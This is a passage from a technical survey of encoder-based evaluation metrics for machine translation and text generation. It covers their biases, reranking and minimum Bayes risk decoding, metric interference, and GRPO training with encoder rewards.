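| COMET-22 | 42 | 30 |
| chrF | 17 | 36 |

The older encoders therefore still have this weakness, and chrF would have been a poor safeguard for Serbian. Checking the language and script explicitly is safer.

### Unfamiliar subjects and informal language

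Most public ratings of translations come from WMT, whose text types recur from year to year. A metric trained on earlier rounds therefore has an advantage when tested on later ones. WMT's organisers wrote in 2022 that fine-tuned metrics were "robust to different domains".

Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, tested translation metrics on biomedical abstracts. Expert linguists produced about 25,000 MQM annotations of translations in 11 language pairs. Correlations on biomedical and WMT text aren't directly comparable, because 72% of the biomedical segments had no errors, compared with 45% of the WMT segments. Zouhar and colleagues therefore measured each metric's lead over the average of three simple overlap metrics, including BLEU and chrF. The lead of fine-tuned metrics such as COMET was much smaller on biomedical text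 than on WMT text, and sometimes negative. BERTScore's lead didn't shrink in this way.

They then retrained COMET to find the cause. One pass over WMT's DA scores gave a Kendall's τ of 0.324 on WMT text and 0.282 on biomedical text. A further pass over WMT's MQM scores raised τ to 0.333 on WMT text but left it nearly unchanged at 0.280 on biomedical text. More pretraining of XLM-R on biomedical text improved BERTScore but not COMET, so the encoder's knowledge of medical language wasn't the main limit. Adding 1,000 biomedical ratings raised COMET's τ from 0.287 to 0.313, and adding 6,000 raised it to 0.328.

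COMET was still the best metric on biomedical text in absolute terms. The study supports collecting some ratings for a new subject more strongly than it supports switching to BERTScore.

Informal language causes similar trouble for xCOMET, a newer and larger encoder. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) compared translations made with and without instructions about audience and intent. With the instructions, an LLM judge's scores rose, but xCOMET's fell by 0.014 to 0.049. The two disagreed on 21–50% of conversations and social media texts, compared with about 10% of more formal texts such as how-to guides. xCOMET gave lower scores to some translations that were better but more informal.

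Unfamiliar training data is only one possible cause. The references were often formal, and scores on chrF++, an overlap metric with no training data, also fell. The comparison relies on an LLM judge, which may itself favor translations that follow instructions.

Training on ratings does help when the references are imperfect. *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References* (2023) fine-tuned Prism, an encoder-decoder metric, on human ratings. This made it more accurate on unseen subjects and less sensitive to machine-translated references. BLEU and chrF tended to be inaccurate with such references.

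### Different scores for the same quality across languages

When a scorer can't determine a translation's quality, training with squared-error loss pushes it towards predicting the average rating for similar texts. That average varies widely by language pair, from 0.51 (German to Czech) to 0.91 (Hindi to Bengali) in WMT's data up to 2023, partly because different systems took part.

Zouhar, Chen and colleagues retrained COMET without the lowest-rated quarter of its English–Chinese training data. The average score of an unchanged set of Chinese test translations rose from 0.770 to 0.789. When they removed the highest-rated quarter instead, the average fell to 0.751. They also trained a version with the competition year in front of each training translation. Changing the year on the test translations from 2019 to 2021 raised their average score from 0.737 to 0.749, because ratings had been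 higher in 2021.

Lavie and colleagues warn that trained scorers are likely to underrate translations into languages with little training data and to score them less consistently. On the 2025 challenge sets, scores also agreed poorly with human ratings for such languages.

Comparing languages fairly requires translations of equal quality. *XQ-MEval* (2026) produced these for nine target languages. GPT-4o inserted major errors into human translations of 102 English sentences, native speakers checked the errors, and software combined them to make versions with zero to five errors. For each number of errors, the study measured how much a metric's average score varied across languages, as a percentage of the mean.

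| Metric | One error (%) | Five errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-22 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| COMET-22 | 2.5 | 7.6 |
| BLEURT | 1.6 | 13.8 |
| xCOMET | 10.0 | 28.7 |

An unbiased metric would have no variation, but these percentages don't show which metric is most biased, because they also depend on each metric's scale. A standard deviation of 0.03 is about 4% of an average score of 0.8 but 15% of 0.2, so a metric whose scores drop sharply for bad translations gets a higher percentage.

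The study corrects for this by z-normalising the scores within each language, using means and standard deviations from the artificial translations. For COMET-22, this raised Kendall's τ between scores and error counts on single translations from 0.42 to 0.48. The test is biased towards this method because it uses the same dataset that supplied the means. Computing the means from ordinary system outputs would be worse because it would hide real differences in quality between languages. If systems translate Lao badly and French well, both languages would average 0.

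The dataset is new, but the encoder metrics in it date from 2023 or earlier. A simpler precaution when comparing two systems is to report both the average and the number of languages each system wins, as Zouhar, Chen and colleagues suggest.

### Long inputs and preferences for length

If a text is longer than an encoder's input limit, software usually cuts off the end, and a mistake in the missing part can't affect the score. CometKiwi encodes the source and translation together in one input of up to 512 tokens, so a 300-token source with a 300-token translation is at least 88 tokens too long. COMET encodes the texts separately, so both would fit.

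Splitting the text avoids the limit but can separate sentences from their context. SEGALE-QE, an entrant in the 2025 competition, matches source sentences with translated ones, gives the worst possible score to any without a counterpart, and averages the results. It is built on MetricX and did slightly worse than MetricX-25 without references, scoring 0.654 against 0.681 on whole systems and 0.509 against 0.524 on single segments. Another entrant, RoBERTa-LS, is a version of COMET trained on longer examples, which were made by joining neighbouring segments and averaging their ratings. It covered only three language pairs, so Lavie and colleagues give no overall result for it.

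Length also affects scores when the whole text fits within the encoder's input limit. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) took professional translations into ten languages, treated them as free of errors, and built passages of one to five consecutive segments from the same document, all within 500 tokens. As the passages grew from one segment to five, CometKiwi's score fell by 1.5 to 5.6 points out of 100, depending on the language. LLM judges also scored the longer passages lower, in one case by up to 13.5 points.

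Zhang, Xu and colleagues traced the cause of the length effect only for MetricX-24, an encoder-decoder. Its training data contained few long translations without errors, so it learned to associate length with errors. Adjusting for length during training largely removed the effect. CometKiwi also learned mostly from single sentences, so the same cause is plausible there.

A second test used 1,759 pairs of translations, one longer than the other, that two professional annotators had judged equal in quality. CometKiwi preferred the shorter version 60% of the time for translations into English and 50% for translations out of English. For xCOMET, the figures were 54% and 52%. If the pairs were evenly divided between the two directions, chance could move each figure by about 3 points, so only CometKiwi's preference on translations into English is clear. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, chose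 the longer version nearly 60% of the time in both directions. The kind of scorer used can therefore affect how verbose and concise systems rank.

Style can change a score without changing the ranking. When Zouhar, Chen and colleagues replaced the references for one German test set with heavily reworded versions, COMET's scores dropped sharply, but the ranking of systems hardly changed (τ = 0.98).

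### Social bias

Encoders learn which words tend to occur together, including stereotyped combinations. *BERTScore is Unfair* (2022) tested metrics for the resulting bias on race, gender, religion, physical appearance, age and socioeconomic status. In one example, the reference is "The carpenter made a desk for the clerk because the clerk needed a desk". One candidate replaces the second "the clerk" with "she", and the other uses "he". Nothing indicates the clerk's gender, so both should get the same score. BERTScore, rescaled to 0–100, gave 70 to "she" and 39 to "he". In a similar sentence about a senior manager, "he" got 71 and "she" got 44.

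Across 396 such pairs, the average difference was between 7 and 21 points for metrics based on pretrained models and below 1.3 for overlap metrics. One source of the difference is how a metric matches words. In a sentence about a nurse, MoverScore matched "she" with "nurse" but "he" with "the".

The average ignores the direction of each difference, so a metric that favoured "he" and "she" equally often would still appear biased. Overlap metrics show almost no difference because neither pronoun matches the noun in the reference. The rescaling also stretches each metric's scores to fill the whole range. The examples follow stereotypes, but the headline figures combine stereotyping with general sensitivity to pronouns.

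The study reduced the gender gap with adapters, small trainable layers inserted into an otherwise fixed encoder. One loss trained the adapters to score both versions of a sentence equally against a neutral reference, and another kept other scores close to their old values. With the smaller BERT, BLEURT's gap fell from 30 points to 10, and its average correlation with human ratings of translations rose from 0.77 to 0.81. BERTScore's gap fell from 8.7 to 4.2 with almost no change in correlation.

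Lavie and colleagues report that translation scorers still showed systematic gender bias on the 2025 challenge sets. Researchers have studied the other five attributes less, and the adapters addressed only gender.

### Score differences and averages

A difference between two systems can be statistically significant but too small for people to notice. The table compares Lavie and colleagues' thresholds for agreement with human raters, at 80% confidence, with the much smaller differences in metric score that are statistically significant at the same confidence level.

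| Metric | Significant in the metric's scores | Significant in human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 0.0041 | 0.017 |
| CometKiwi | 0.0046 | 0.048 |
| BERTScore | 0.0029 | 0.014 |
| BLEU | 0.87 | 3.0 |

A difference of 0.01 in COMET-22 is probably not due to chance, but it is weak evidence that people would find one system better. The same difference in CometKiwi is even weaker evidence. A larger test set allows smaller differences to reach statistical significance, but it doesn't make them more important to a reader.

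Averages can also hide serious failures. In Zouhar, Chen and colleagues' tests on English to German, COMET-22 gave a real system an average score of 0.837 and empty lines 0.335. If 3% of the system's translations were empty, its average would fall by only 0.015, less than the 0.017 gap that predicts a difference in human ratings. The lowest-scoring outputs are therefore worth reading, though they won't include every bad translation, because scores for single outputs are much less reliable than system averages. In *XQ-MEval*'s test with nine languages, COMET-22's correlation with known quality was 0.89 for whole systems and 0.42 for single translations.

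### Software versions and checkpoints

"COMET" refers to many checkpoints, which are saved sets of model weights, and even one checkpoint can give different scores in different software. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues scored the same translations with the same COMET-22 checkpoint in two versions of the official package. The English to German score rose from 0.796 in version 1.1.2 to 0.837 in version 2.2.2, while the English to Chinese score fell from 0.911 to 0.862. Both changes are more than twice the 0.017 threshold. The older version installs without warning on Python 3.7.

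Lowering the numerical precision of an encoder's weights can also cause errors. Storing the weights as 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones made scoring faster on a graphics processor and left the results almost unchanged. Converting them to 8-bit integers reduced the share of system pairs ranked in the same order as the human ratings from 88.5% to 38.5%. The average score for English to German rose from 0.822 to 0.852, so checking the average alone would not have revealed the problem.

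Readers often can't check for such differences. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues examined 417 papers from 2021 to 2024 and found at least 50 with COMET scores but no named checkpoint. Their package, sacreCOMET, generates a short label that authors can print next to their scores, listing the checkpoint, software versions and precision.

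## What is gained and lost by choosing outputs with an encoder's score?

Reranking, also known as best-of-*n* selection, scores *n* candidates from the generator and keeps the one with the highest score. The generator's weights stay the same, so this works even with a model that users can't retrain. It requires *n* runs of the generator and *n* of the encoder.

The candidates have to differ, so the software samples each token at random according to the generator's probabilities instead of always taking the most probable one. If every candidate contains the same mistake, the chosen output will contain it too, however good the scorer is.

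### Choosing among answers

In answer-sentence selection, an early use of reranking, the candidate sentences come from a search engine rather than a generator, and the scorer picks the one that answers the question. Garg, Vu and Moschitti (2019), in *TANDA*, fine-tuned the larger RoBERTa as a cross-encoder that reads the question and one candidate sentence together. They trained it first on a general set of 57,000 questions with sentences from Wikipedia, then on the much smaller dataset for the target task.

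Mean average precision, which is 1 when every correct sentence ranks above every wrong one, rose from an earlier best of 0.834 to 0.920 on WikiQA and from 0.875 to 0.943 on TREC-QA. The TREC-QA test has only 68 questions, so its score is imprecise. On three sets of questions with about 100 candidate sentences each, two of them drawn from users of Amazon's Alexa, the top-ranked sentence was correct 71%, 75% and 58% of the time, compared with 71%, 63% and 53% without the general first stage.

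For mathematics, the candidates are whole chains of reasoning. Li, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier*, sampled 100 solutions per problem from OpenAI's generators, using five prompts. Their method, DIVERSE, fine-tunes the larger DeBERTaV3 on solutions to 1,000 training questions to predict whether a solution reaches the right answer. It then adds up the predicted probabilities of solutions that share a final answer and chooses the answer with the largest total.

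Suppose three solutions end in 18, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and two end in 26, with 0.9 and 0.3. Choosing the highest-scoring solution gives 26, but the weighted vote gives 18, because its probabilities add up to 1.5 and those for 26 add up to 1.2. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, the set of school word problems.

| Generator | Majority vote (%) | Verifier alone (%) | Weighted vote (%) |
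|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 21.3 | 27.0 | 30.6 |
| text-davinci-002 | 61.3 | 62.7 | 68.9 |
| code-davinci-002 | 80.0 | 65.9 | 82.3 |

With the strongest generator, the verifier alone did 14 points worse than a plain majority vote. A likely reason is that the encoder often overrates a wrong solution among the 100, and taking the top score selects it. One overrated solution has little effect on a vote that includes dozens of others.

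Both methods are now outdated. In question answering, a generator now usually writes the answer from several retrieved passages, and cross-encoders choose which passages it reads. Current generators solve nearly all of GSM8K on the first attempt. On harder problems, people still sample many solutions and choose one by voting or with a verifier, but the verifier is usually a decoder or a program that checks the answer exactly.

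### Guiding the generator as it writes

Reranking can only choose among finished texts. *PPL-MCTS* (Chaffin, Claveau and Kijak, 2022) instead uses a classifier's score to choose each token, for example to make a product review positive. Because a classifier is unreliable on the first few words of a text, the method scores completed texts. It treats writing as a tree in which each branch adds a token, and explores it with Monte Carlo tree search. The search repeatedly follows a promising branch, has the generator complete the text from there, scores the result, and passes that score back to every token along the branch. After a fixed number of rounds, it writes the token it has tried most often and starts again for the next one. This gave state-of-the-art results on reviews and emotional tweets without retraining the generator, though reranking was also competitive when the candidates were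 diverse enough. The search takes far more computation than reranking because it needs many completions for every token. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) later guided the search with a network that reinforcement learning had already trained to score unfinished text.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

COMET and BLEURT need a reference. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding does without human translations by using the candidates as references for each other.

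Let *u*(*h*, *r*) be the metric's score for a translation *h* given a reference *r*. Human translators would translate a source *x* in many ways, each with some probability *P*(*r* | *x*). The best candidate is the one with the highest expected score,

Σᵣ *P*(*r* | *x*) *u*(*h*, *r*).

Nobody knows these probabilities, so MBR substitutes the generator's own. Summing over every possible translation is also impossible, so it draws samples *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ from the generator and chooses the candidate with the highest average,

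(1/*n*) Σⱼ *u*(*h*, *y*ⱼ).

The candidates are usually the same *n* samples. (The name comes from decision theory, where risk means expected loss, and maximising an expected score is the same as minimising an expected loss.)

This example uses the German sentence "Die Sitzung beginnt um neun Uhr", three candidates and made-up scores. It leaves out each candidate's comparison with itself, which would add about the same amount to every row.

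| Candidate | A as reference | B as reference | C as reference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: The meeting starts at nine | – | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| B: The session begins at nine | 0.80 | – | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| C: The meeting begins at ten | 0.66 | 0.64 | – | 0.65 |

MBR chooses A. C has the wrong time, and the error is detectable because the other two candidates agree with each other. This works like a majority vote, except that the texts don't have to match word for word.

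MBR computes *n*² scores for *n* candidates. With BLEURT, each score requires a full run of the encoder, so choosing among 1,000 candidates for one sentence takes a million runs. COMET encodes the source and each candidate once, which takes *n* + 1 runs, and then runs its small network *n*² times.

Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, found that most of this work can be avoided. Scoring 1,000 English–German candidates against only five randomly chosen references took 5,000 runs and still gave much higher BLEURT scores than ordinary decoding. A reference-free metric can also shorten the list first. Cutting 128 candidates to 32 takes 128 runs, and the comparisons that follow take 1,024 runs instead of 16,384.

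### How people rated the chosen translations

Freitag and colleagues compared MBR with beam search, which looks for the generator's most probable translation. They drew 1,000 samples per sentence, and professional translators marked errors in the results using the MQM scheme. The table shows average error points per segment (lower is better) and BLEU for English to German.

| Method | English to German: errors | German to English: errors | English to German: BLEU |
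|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.03 | 0.35 | 34.3 |
| MBR with BLEU | 1.86 | 0.32 | 34.7 |
| MBR with chrF | 2.14 | 0.38 | 34.2 |
| MBR with YiSi-1 | 2.45 | 0.31 | 34.2 |
| MBR with BLEURT, older version | 1.57 | 0.30 | 29.2 |
| MBR with BLEURT, newer version | 1.66 | 0.27 | 25.4 |

Choosing with BLEURT removed about a fifth of the error points in German, a statistically significant gain. Major errors in terminology fell from 151 to 98 and major omissions from 18 to 7. The gains in English were small. The translations that people preferred scored up to nine BLEU points lower, because choosing with BLEURT allows less common wording that shares fewer words with the reference.

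Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding relies on the generator's samples to stand in for human translations. When Freitag and colleagues switched to a generator with a quarter as many parameters, BLEURT still scored its MBR translations above its beam-search ones, 70.5 to 69.7. But professional translators rated the MBR translations lower, at 3.55 compared with 4.31 on a scale from 0 to 6.

Reranking with a metric that needs no reference takes less computation, but it produced worse translations in the same study. Freitag and colleagues used two reference-free versions of COMET to choose among the 1,000 samples from the larger generator. People rated the results 4.05 and 3.44, compared with 4.47 for beam search and 4.67 for MBR with BLEURT. The first of these metrics scored its own choices at 60.6 and a professional human translation at 39.7. Some of the chosen translations had nothing to do with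 the source. MBR gives such a candidate a low average because it resembles none of the others, whereas a reranker relies on a single score. Newer reference-free metrics still have similar faults. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) shows that MetricX and xCOMET can give high scores to translations into the wrong language, and training on such scores can amplify this fault.

### Why the score overstates the gain

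Even a scorer that is right on average will exaggerate the quality of the candidates it ranks highest. Suppose that a candidate's score is its true quality plus an error, and that quality and error are independent and both follow a bell curve. Let ρ be the correlation between score and quality among candidates for the same input. A candidate that scores *g* points above the average candidate is then, on average, only ρ²*g* points better. If ρ is 0.5, a quarter of the apparent gain is real and the rest is error, because picking the highest score favors candidates whose errors raise their scores as well as candidates of high quality.

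Adding candidates raises the top score, but each addition helps less. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 10 is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 and the best of 1,000 is 3.2. If expected quality rises linearly with the score, the real gain grows in proportion. But if the scorer badly overrates a rare kind of mistake, quality can fall as the top score rises, because a larger pool is more likely to contain that mistake.

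The meeting example shows how MBR can select a translation with such a mistake. Suppose the metric is barely sensitive to the time, so that every comparison between C and another candidate scores 0.24 higher. The averages become 0.85 for A, 0.83 for B and 0.89 for C. C has the most typical wording because it shares "meeting" with A and "begins" with B, so MBR now selects it even though it is the only wrong translation.

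### Numbers and names

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, found COMET making this mistake. They drew 100 samples for each of about 2,000 sentences, half into German and half into English, ran MBR with four metrics, and checked by hand every number that didn't seem to match the source. The share of numbers that were actually wrong was 4.4% with BLEU, 4.6% with chrF++, 7.2% with a version of COMET trained on DA scores, and 16.6% with one trained on MQM scores. In one case, a musician left his band in 1970 in the source but in 1980 in COMET's choice. COMET's choices also got people's names wrong, such as "Tebboene" for President Tebboune.

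To test this directly, Amrhein and Sennrich made small changes to correct translations and measured how much the DA version's average score fell. Replacing one digit in a number lowered the score by 0.011 points in German and 0.024 in English. Replacing one letter in an ordinary noun lowered it by 0.180 and 0.270, more than ten times as much, even though a misspelled noun, unlike a wrong date, is usually harmless. The gap remained when they used human translations as references, so the metric itself is at fault, not only the rough samples that MBR compares.

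Beam search got more numbers right than any of the MBR methods. A test that used only beam-search output would therefore include few wrong numbers and could make a metric look better than it is. Selecting outputs with the metric exposes its weakness on numbers because selection searches a large and varied pool for the outputs the metric scores highest.

Amrhein and Sennrich retrained COMET after adding 61,000 translations with altered numbers and names, to which they gave lower ratings. Translations chosen with the retrained model had fewer wrong numbers, but those into German still had more number mismatches than translations chosen with BLEU or chrF++. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that XLM-R learns very similar vectors for different numbers during pretraining, which fine-tuning can't easily undo. The two COMET models date from 2020 and 2021, and the study covers one pair of languages.

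### When other metrics share the error

One precaution is to select outputs with one metric and evaluate them with another. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) tested whether this works in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They drew 128 translations per segment from Gemini 1.0 Pro, a generative model from Google, and selected among them with many metrics. The table gives average scores over 14 language pairs. The baseline is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Lower scores are better for MetricX, and higher scores are better for the other metrics.

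| Selected with | MetricX | xCOMET | COMET-22 | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (greedy decoding) | 1.58 | 82.3 | 85.2 | 57.2 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 84.9 | 50.3 |
| xCOMET | 1.25 | 89.9 | 85.0 | 50.4 |
| COMET-22 | 1.40 | 84.7 | 87.4 | 55.3 |
| chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 85.7 | 58.6 |

Each metric gives its best score to the outputs selected with it. Outputs selected with MetricX also score well on xCOMET, and vice versa, so someone who selected with MetricX and evaluated with xCOMET would report a clear improvement.

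Human raters marked errors in 400 segments for each of six language pairs, and they generally found translations selected with a single metric no better than those from greedy decoding. In a few cases the selected translations were significantly worse, as with MetricX on Chinese to English. For a source sentence meaning that a seller hasn't shipped an item yet but can do so in the afternoon, selection with either MetricX or xCOMET produced a fluent translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock.

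This result contradicts the gains that Freitag and colleagues measured three years earlier. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that those gains came largely from fluency and style. Newer generators already handle both well, so there is less to gain and the loss of accuracy becomes noticeable. But only one person rated each translation, so the study could have missed small improvements.

Their remedy is to select with an ensemble, in which each metric ranks the 128 candidates and the software chooses the one with the best average rank. The most successful ensemble mixed trained metrics with overlap metrics such as chrF. People rated its translations significantly better than those from greedy decoding, and it did best in five of the six language pairs. To win, a bad translation has to score well on several metrics at once, and metrics of different kinds tend to make different mistakes. The drawback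 is that every metric has to run on every pair of candidates, unless a first filter shortens the list.

The bell-curve model also shows why a metric related to the one used for selection is a poor check on the gain. If the selecting metric has ρ = 0.5 and a second metric has equally large but independent errors, the second metric shows a quarter of the first one's gain, which is the true improvement. If their errors correlate at 0.5, it shows 62.5%, two and a half times the true improvement. Trained translation metrics learn from much the same ratings, often with the same encoder, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

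*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls the general problem metric interference, which means using the same or a related metric both to build a system and to evaluate it. In the paper's English-to-Chinese experiment, using COMET-22 to choose among 20 translations raised the COMET-22 score from 87.2 to 88.4. The CometKiwi and xCOMET scores rose too, but chrF fell from 43.2 to 39.8. COMET and chrF still moved in the same direction on about 63% of segments. On most of the others, COMET rose and chrF fell.

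Interference is weaker when the metric only chooses training data. Pombal and colleagues used different metrics to select the 80,000 highest-scoring examples from a pool of 10 million, and fine-tuned a small generator on each selection. Each metric tended to give higher scores to the generator trained on its own selection, but most metrics of both kinds scored generators trained on filtered data above those trained on random data.

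The effect distorted a public ranking in the 2024 WMT competition, where Unbabel's Tower-v2 used COMET for MBR decoding. Automatic metrics ranked it first in all 11 language pairs, but human raters did not. Pombal and colleagues measured how well metrics agreed with human raters on comparisons involving Tower-v2. Soft pairwise accuracy was 0.828 for COMET, 0.822 for MetricX and 0.820 for xCOMET, so switching to another trained metric didn't help.

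Pombal and colleagues propose a correction, MintAdjust, which learns to predict COMET's score from other metrics' scores on translations that COMET didn't influence. It then replaces COMET's score for the affected system with the prediction. In its standard form, it matched plain COMET over all systems (0.828 for both) and was slightly better among the strongest ones (0.685 against 0.678). A version that used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other systems reached 0.866, but they found that combination by trying several on the same test data.

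### Evaluating a system that selects

The practical rule is to select outputs with one scorer and evaluate them with both an unrelated scorer and people. An unrelated metric isn't enough alone because it may be weak. In the Tower-v2 comparisons, chrF reached only 0.596, far below the metric used for selection. Overlap metrics can also penalise selection unfairly, as BLEU did when people preferred BLEURT's choices. It is reassuring if chrF rises along with the selection metric, but a fall may mean that the translations are worse or only that they use less common words.

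An LLM judge is a stronger alternative, because tuning to automatic metrics hardly affected GPT-4.1's agreement with human raters in the 2025 WMT evaluation. But it cannot also be used to select the outputs, because Pombal and colleagues found that LLM judges also overrate translations selected using their own scores.

Human raters should see the selected output and the generator's ordinary output for the same inputs, without knowing which is which. They also need the source, because the errors that remain after selection tend to be fluent. Numbers and names should be checked separately.

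## Does training a generator on an encoder's score improve it?

Training a generator on an encoder's score changes its weights, which should make a single output better. Selection leaves the generator unchanged, so every new request requires generating and scoring many outputs. In most experiments, training did improve the outputs, at least according to LLM judges and automatic metrics. When people compared the outputs, the gains ranged from large to undetectable.

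### The training loop

Most recent studies use GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematics. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores for its own outputs instead of by copying examples. One round of GRPO works as follows.

1. The generator writes *G* different outputs for the same prompt, usually between four and eight.
2. The encoder scores each output, which gives the rewards *r*₁, …, *r*_G.
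3. The software converts each reward into an advantage, *A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)/σᵣ, where *r̄* and σᵣ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.
4. It adjusts the generator's weights to make outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely.

If four outputs get rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.224. The advantages are then about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so training reinforces the best output three times as strongly as the second best.

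GRPO gives rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 the same advantages as four evenly spaced rewards with larger gaps, because only relative differences within the group count. Bradley-Terry scores therefore work without adjustment, even though they aren't comparable between prompts, and rescaling BERTScore by its baseline doesn't change the advantages. But when all the outputs are about equally good, GRPO magnifies whatever small errors separate their scores.

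Two limits keep the generator from changing too fast or too far. Let ρ be an output's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the generator wrote it. GRPO maximises the average over the group of

min(ρᵢ*A*ᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*ᵢ) − β*D*ᵢ,

where clip keeps ρ between the two bounds. With ε = 0.2, a common choice, there is no further benefit in raising a good output's probability once it has risen by 20%.

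The second limit is the KL penalty, β*D*, where *D* measures how far the generator has drifted from what it was before this training. A common estimate is *D* = *q* − log *q* − 1, where *q* is the original model's probability for the output divided by the current model's. *D* is 0 if the two probabilities are equal, 0.19 if the current model has doubled the probability, and 1.40 if it has multiplied it by ten. A larger β keeps the generator closer to its original behaviour.

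### PrefBERT: a reward learned from ratings

GRPO became popular for mathematics because a program can check a final answer. A program can't check explanations or advice this way. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder called PrefBERT to supply the reward for such text.

PrefBERT is the smaller ModernBERT (150 million parameters), fine-tuned on 19,000 answers rated from 1 to 5 for quality. Like BLEURT, it is a cross-encoder that takes a reference answer and a generated one as input, without the question. A rating *s* becomes a target *r* = (*s* − 1)/4, so a 4 becomes 0.75. The encoder predicts *r* through the usual linear layer and sigmoid, and is trained with squared-error loss.

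Li and colleagues used the encoder's score to train two versions of Qwen2.5, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, on about 29,500 prompts with reference answers. The prompts came from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, machine-written instructions, and instructions that a model had written to fit existing documents. For comparison, they trained the same generators with ROUGE, BERTScore, and GRM, a 3-billion-parameter reward model that needs no reference. They also fine-tuned the generators to imitate the reference answers.

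GPT-4 then rated answers to about 3,300 new prompts from 1 to 5. The last two columns cover only the larger generator.

| Training | GPT-4 rating, 3B | GPT-4 rating, 1.5B | Human rating | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 3.21 | 3.21 | 194 |
| GRPO with PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.74 | 3.36 | 258 |
| GRPO with GRM | 3.99 | 3.79 | 2.55 | 710 |
| GRPO with BERTScore | 3.49 | 2.47 | 3.23 | 180 |
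| GRPO with ROUGE | 3.37 | 2.62 | 3.31 | 182 |
| Imitating the references | 2.59 | 2.57 | 1.93 | 146 |

In GPT-4's ratings, training on PrefBERT improved both generators about as much as training on a reward model 20 times its size. Both also scored above a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 without this training (3.69). Training on BERTScore made both generators worse, and the smaller one much worse.

Li and colleagues suggest that ROUGE and BERTScore gave too weak a signal, since their rewards varied little during training. A narrow range can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. The score differences within a group were probably only weakly related to quality.

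The low ratings may be due as much to the references as to BERTScore. The smaller generator was rated about as low after training to imitate the references (2.57) as after training on BERTScore (2.47). Training on BERTScore lowered its rating most on the Reddit questions, whose references are casual forum posts (from 3.61 to 2.34), and much less on the machine-written instructions (from 3.44 to 3.05). A similarity reward pulls the generator towards the reference even when the generator's own answer was better. PrefBERT also compares answers with a reference, but it has learned which differences matter by training on ratings.

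### What human raters preferred

Four members of the team rated answers from the larger generators to 150 prompts, without knowing which model had written each one. Of the trained generators, they rated the one trained with PrefBERT highest. They found the GRM-trained generator's answers far too long, but GPT-4 rated that generator as highly as the PrefBERT-trained one, even though its prompt included an instruction to consider conciseness.

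PrefBERT's lead in the human ratings is less certain. Its overall average of 3.36 is lower than its average on each of the three datasets (3.55, 3.6 and 3.5), which is impossible, so at least one of these figures is wrong. If the dataset averages are right, the gain over the untrained generator is about twice the gain calculated from the overall average. The raters also ranked answers from seven models. The estimated chance of being the preferred answer was 17.4% for PrefBERT, 17.1% for ROUGE and 12.6% for the untrained generator. Training on PrefBERT therefore probably improved the generator, but its result in the rankings was only slightly better than ROUGE's.

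Some of the improvement was in presentation. After training with PrefBERT, 81% of answers used structured formatting such as headings and lists, up from 29%, and the raters often called these answers more readable. They also found that the generator followed length instructions more reliably.

### Cosine similarity as the reward

An embedding model can supply a reward without any ratings. Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, tried this on explanations for Italian medical-school entrance questions. Their generator, with 8 billion parameters, had first trained on textbooks and on explanations written by tutors. In the GRPO stage, it received points for the right answer, the right format and a non-empty section of reasoning, plus

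*R* = 4[cos(*g*, *t*) − cos(*g*, *m*)],

where *g* is the vector of the generated explanation, *t* is the vector of the tutor's, and *m* is the average vector of a random sample from the dataset. Pappone and colleagues describe the scorer, qwen3-0.6B, as encoder-only, although Qwen3 is a family of left-to-right models. The method would work in the same way with any bi-encoder.

The similarity reward subtracts the second term because explanations in this field all have similar vectors. The term is larger for an explanation that resembles the average one, so the generator gains little from writing generic text about medicine. A constant baseline like BERTScore's would not have this effect, because GRPO would cancel it out. The factor of 4 sets how much similarity counts relative to the other three rewards.

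Three LLM judges compared explanations in pairs, and their choices were converted to Elo ratings. The generator trained with cosine similarity as the reward scored 1,554, compared with 1,507 when the reward was ROUGE and 1,481 when it was an LLM judge. A version with the textbook and tutor training but no GRPO scored 1,485. On the usual Elo scale, cosine would win about 57% of comparisons against ROUGE and 60% against the version without GRPO. Adding ROUGE to cosine gave 1,542, a difference too small to matter.

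The explanations improved, but the answers did not. Accuracy on a set of reasoning questions was 58% with each of the three rewards. No reported version used only the points for answer, format and reasoning, so we can't attribute all of the gain over the version without GRPO to cosine similarity.

### Translation: which metric goes up

Translation has better-tested scorers. In *MT-R1-Zero*, Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 on about 13,000 Chinese–English examples, sampling eight translations per source and using no KL penalty. They compared three rewards: BLEU, CometKiwi and the sum of the two. The table shows English-to-Chinese scores for the 7-billion-parameter generator.

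| Reward | BLEU | CometKiwi | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
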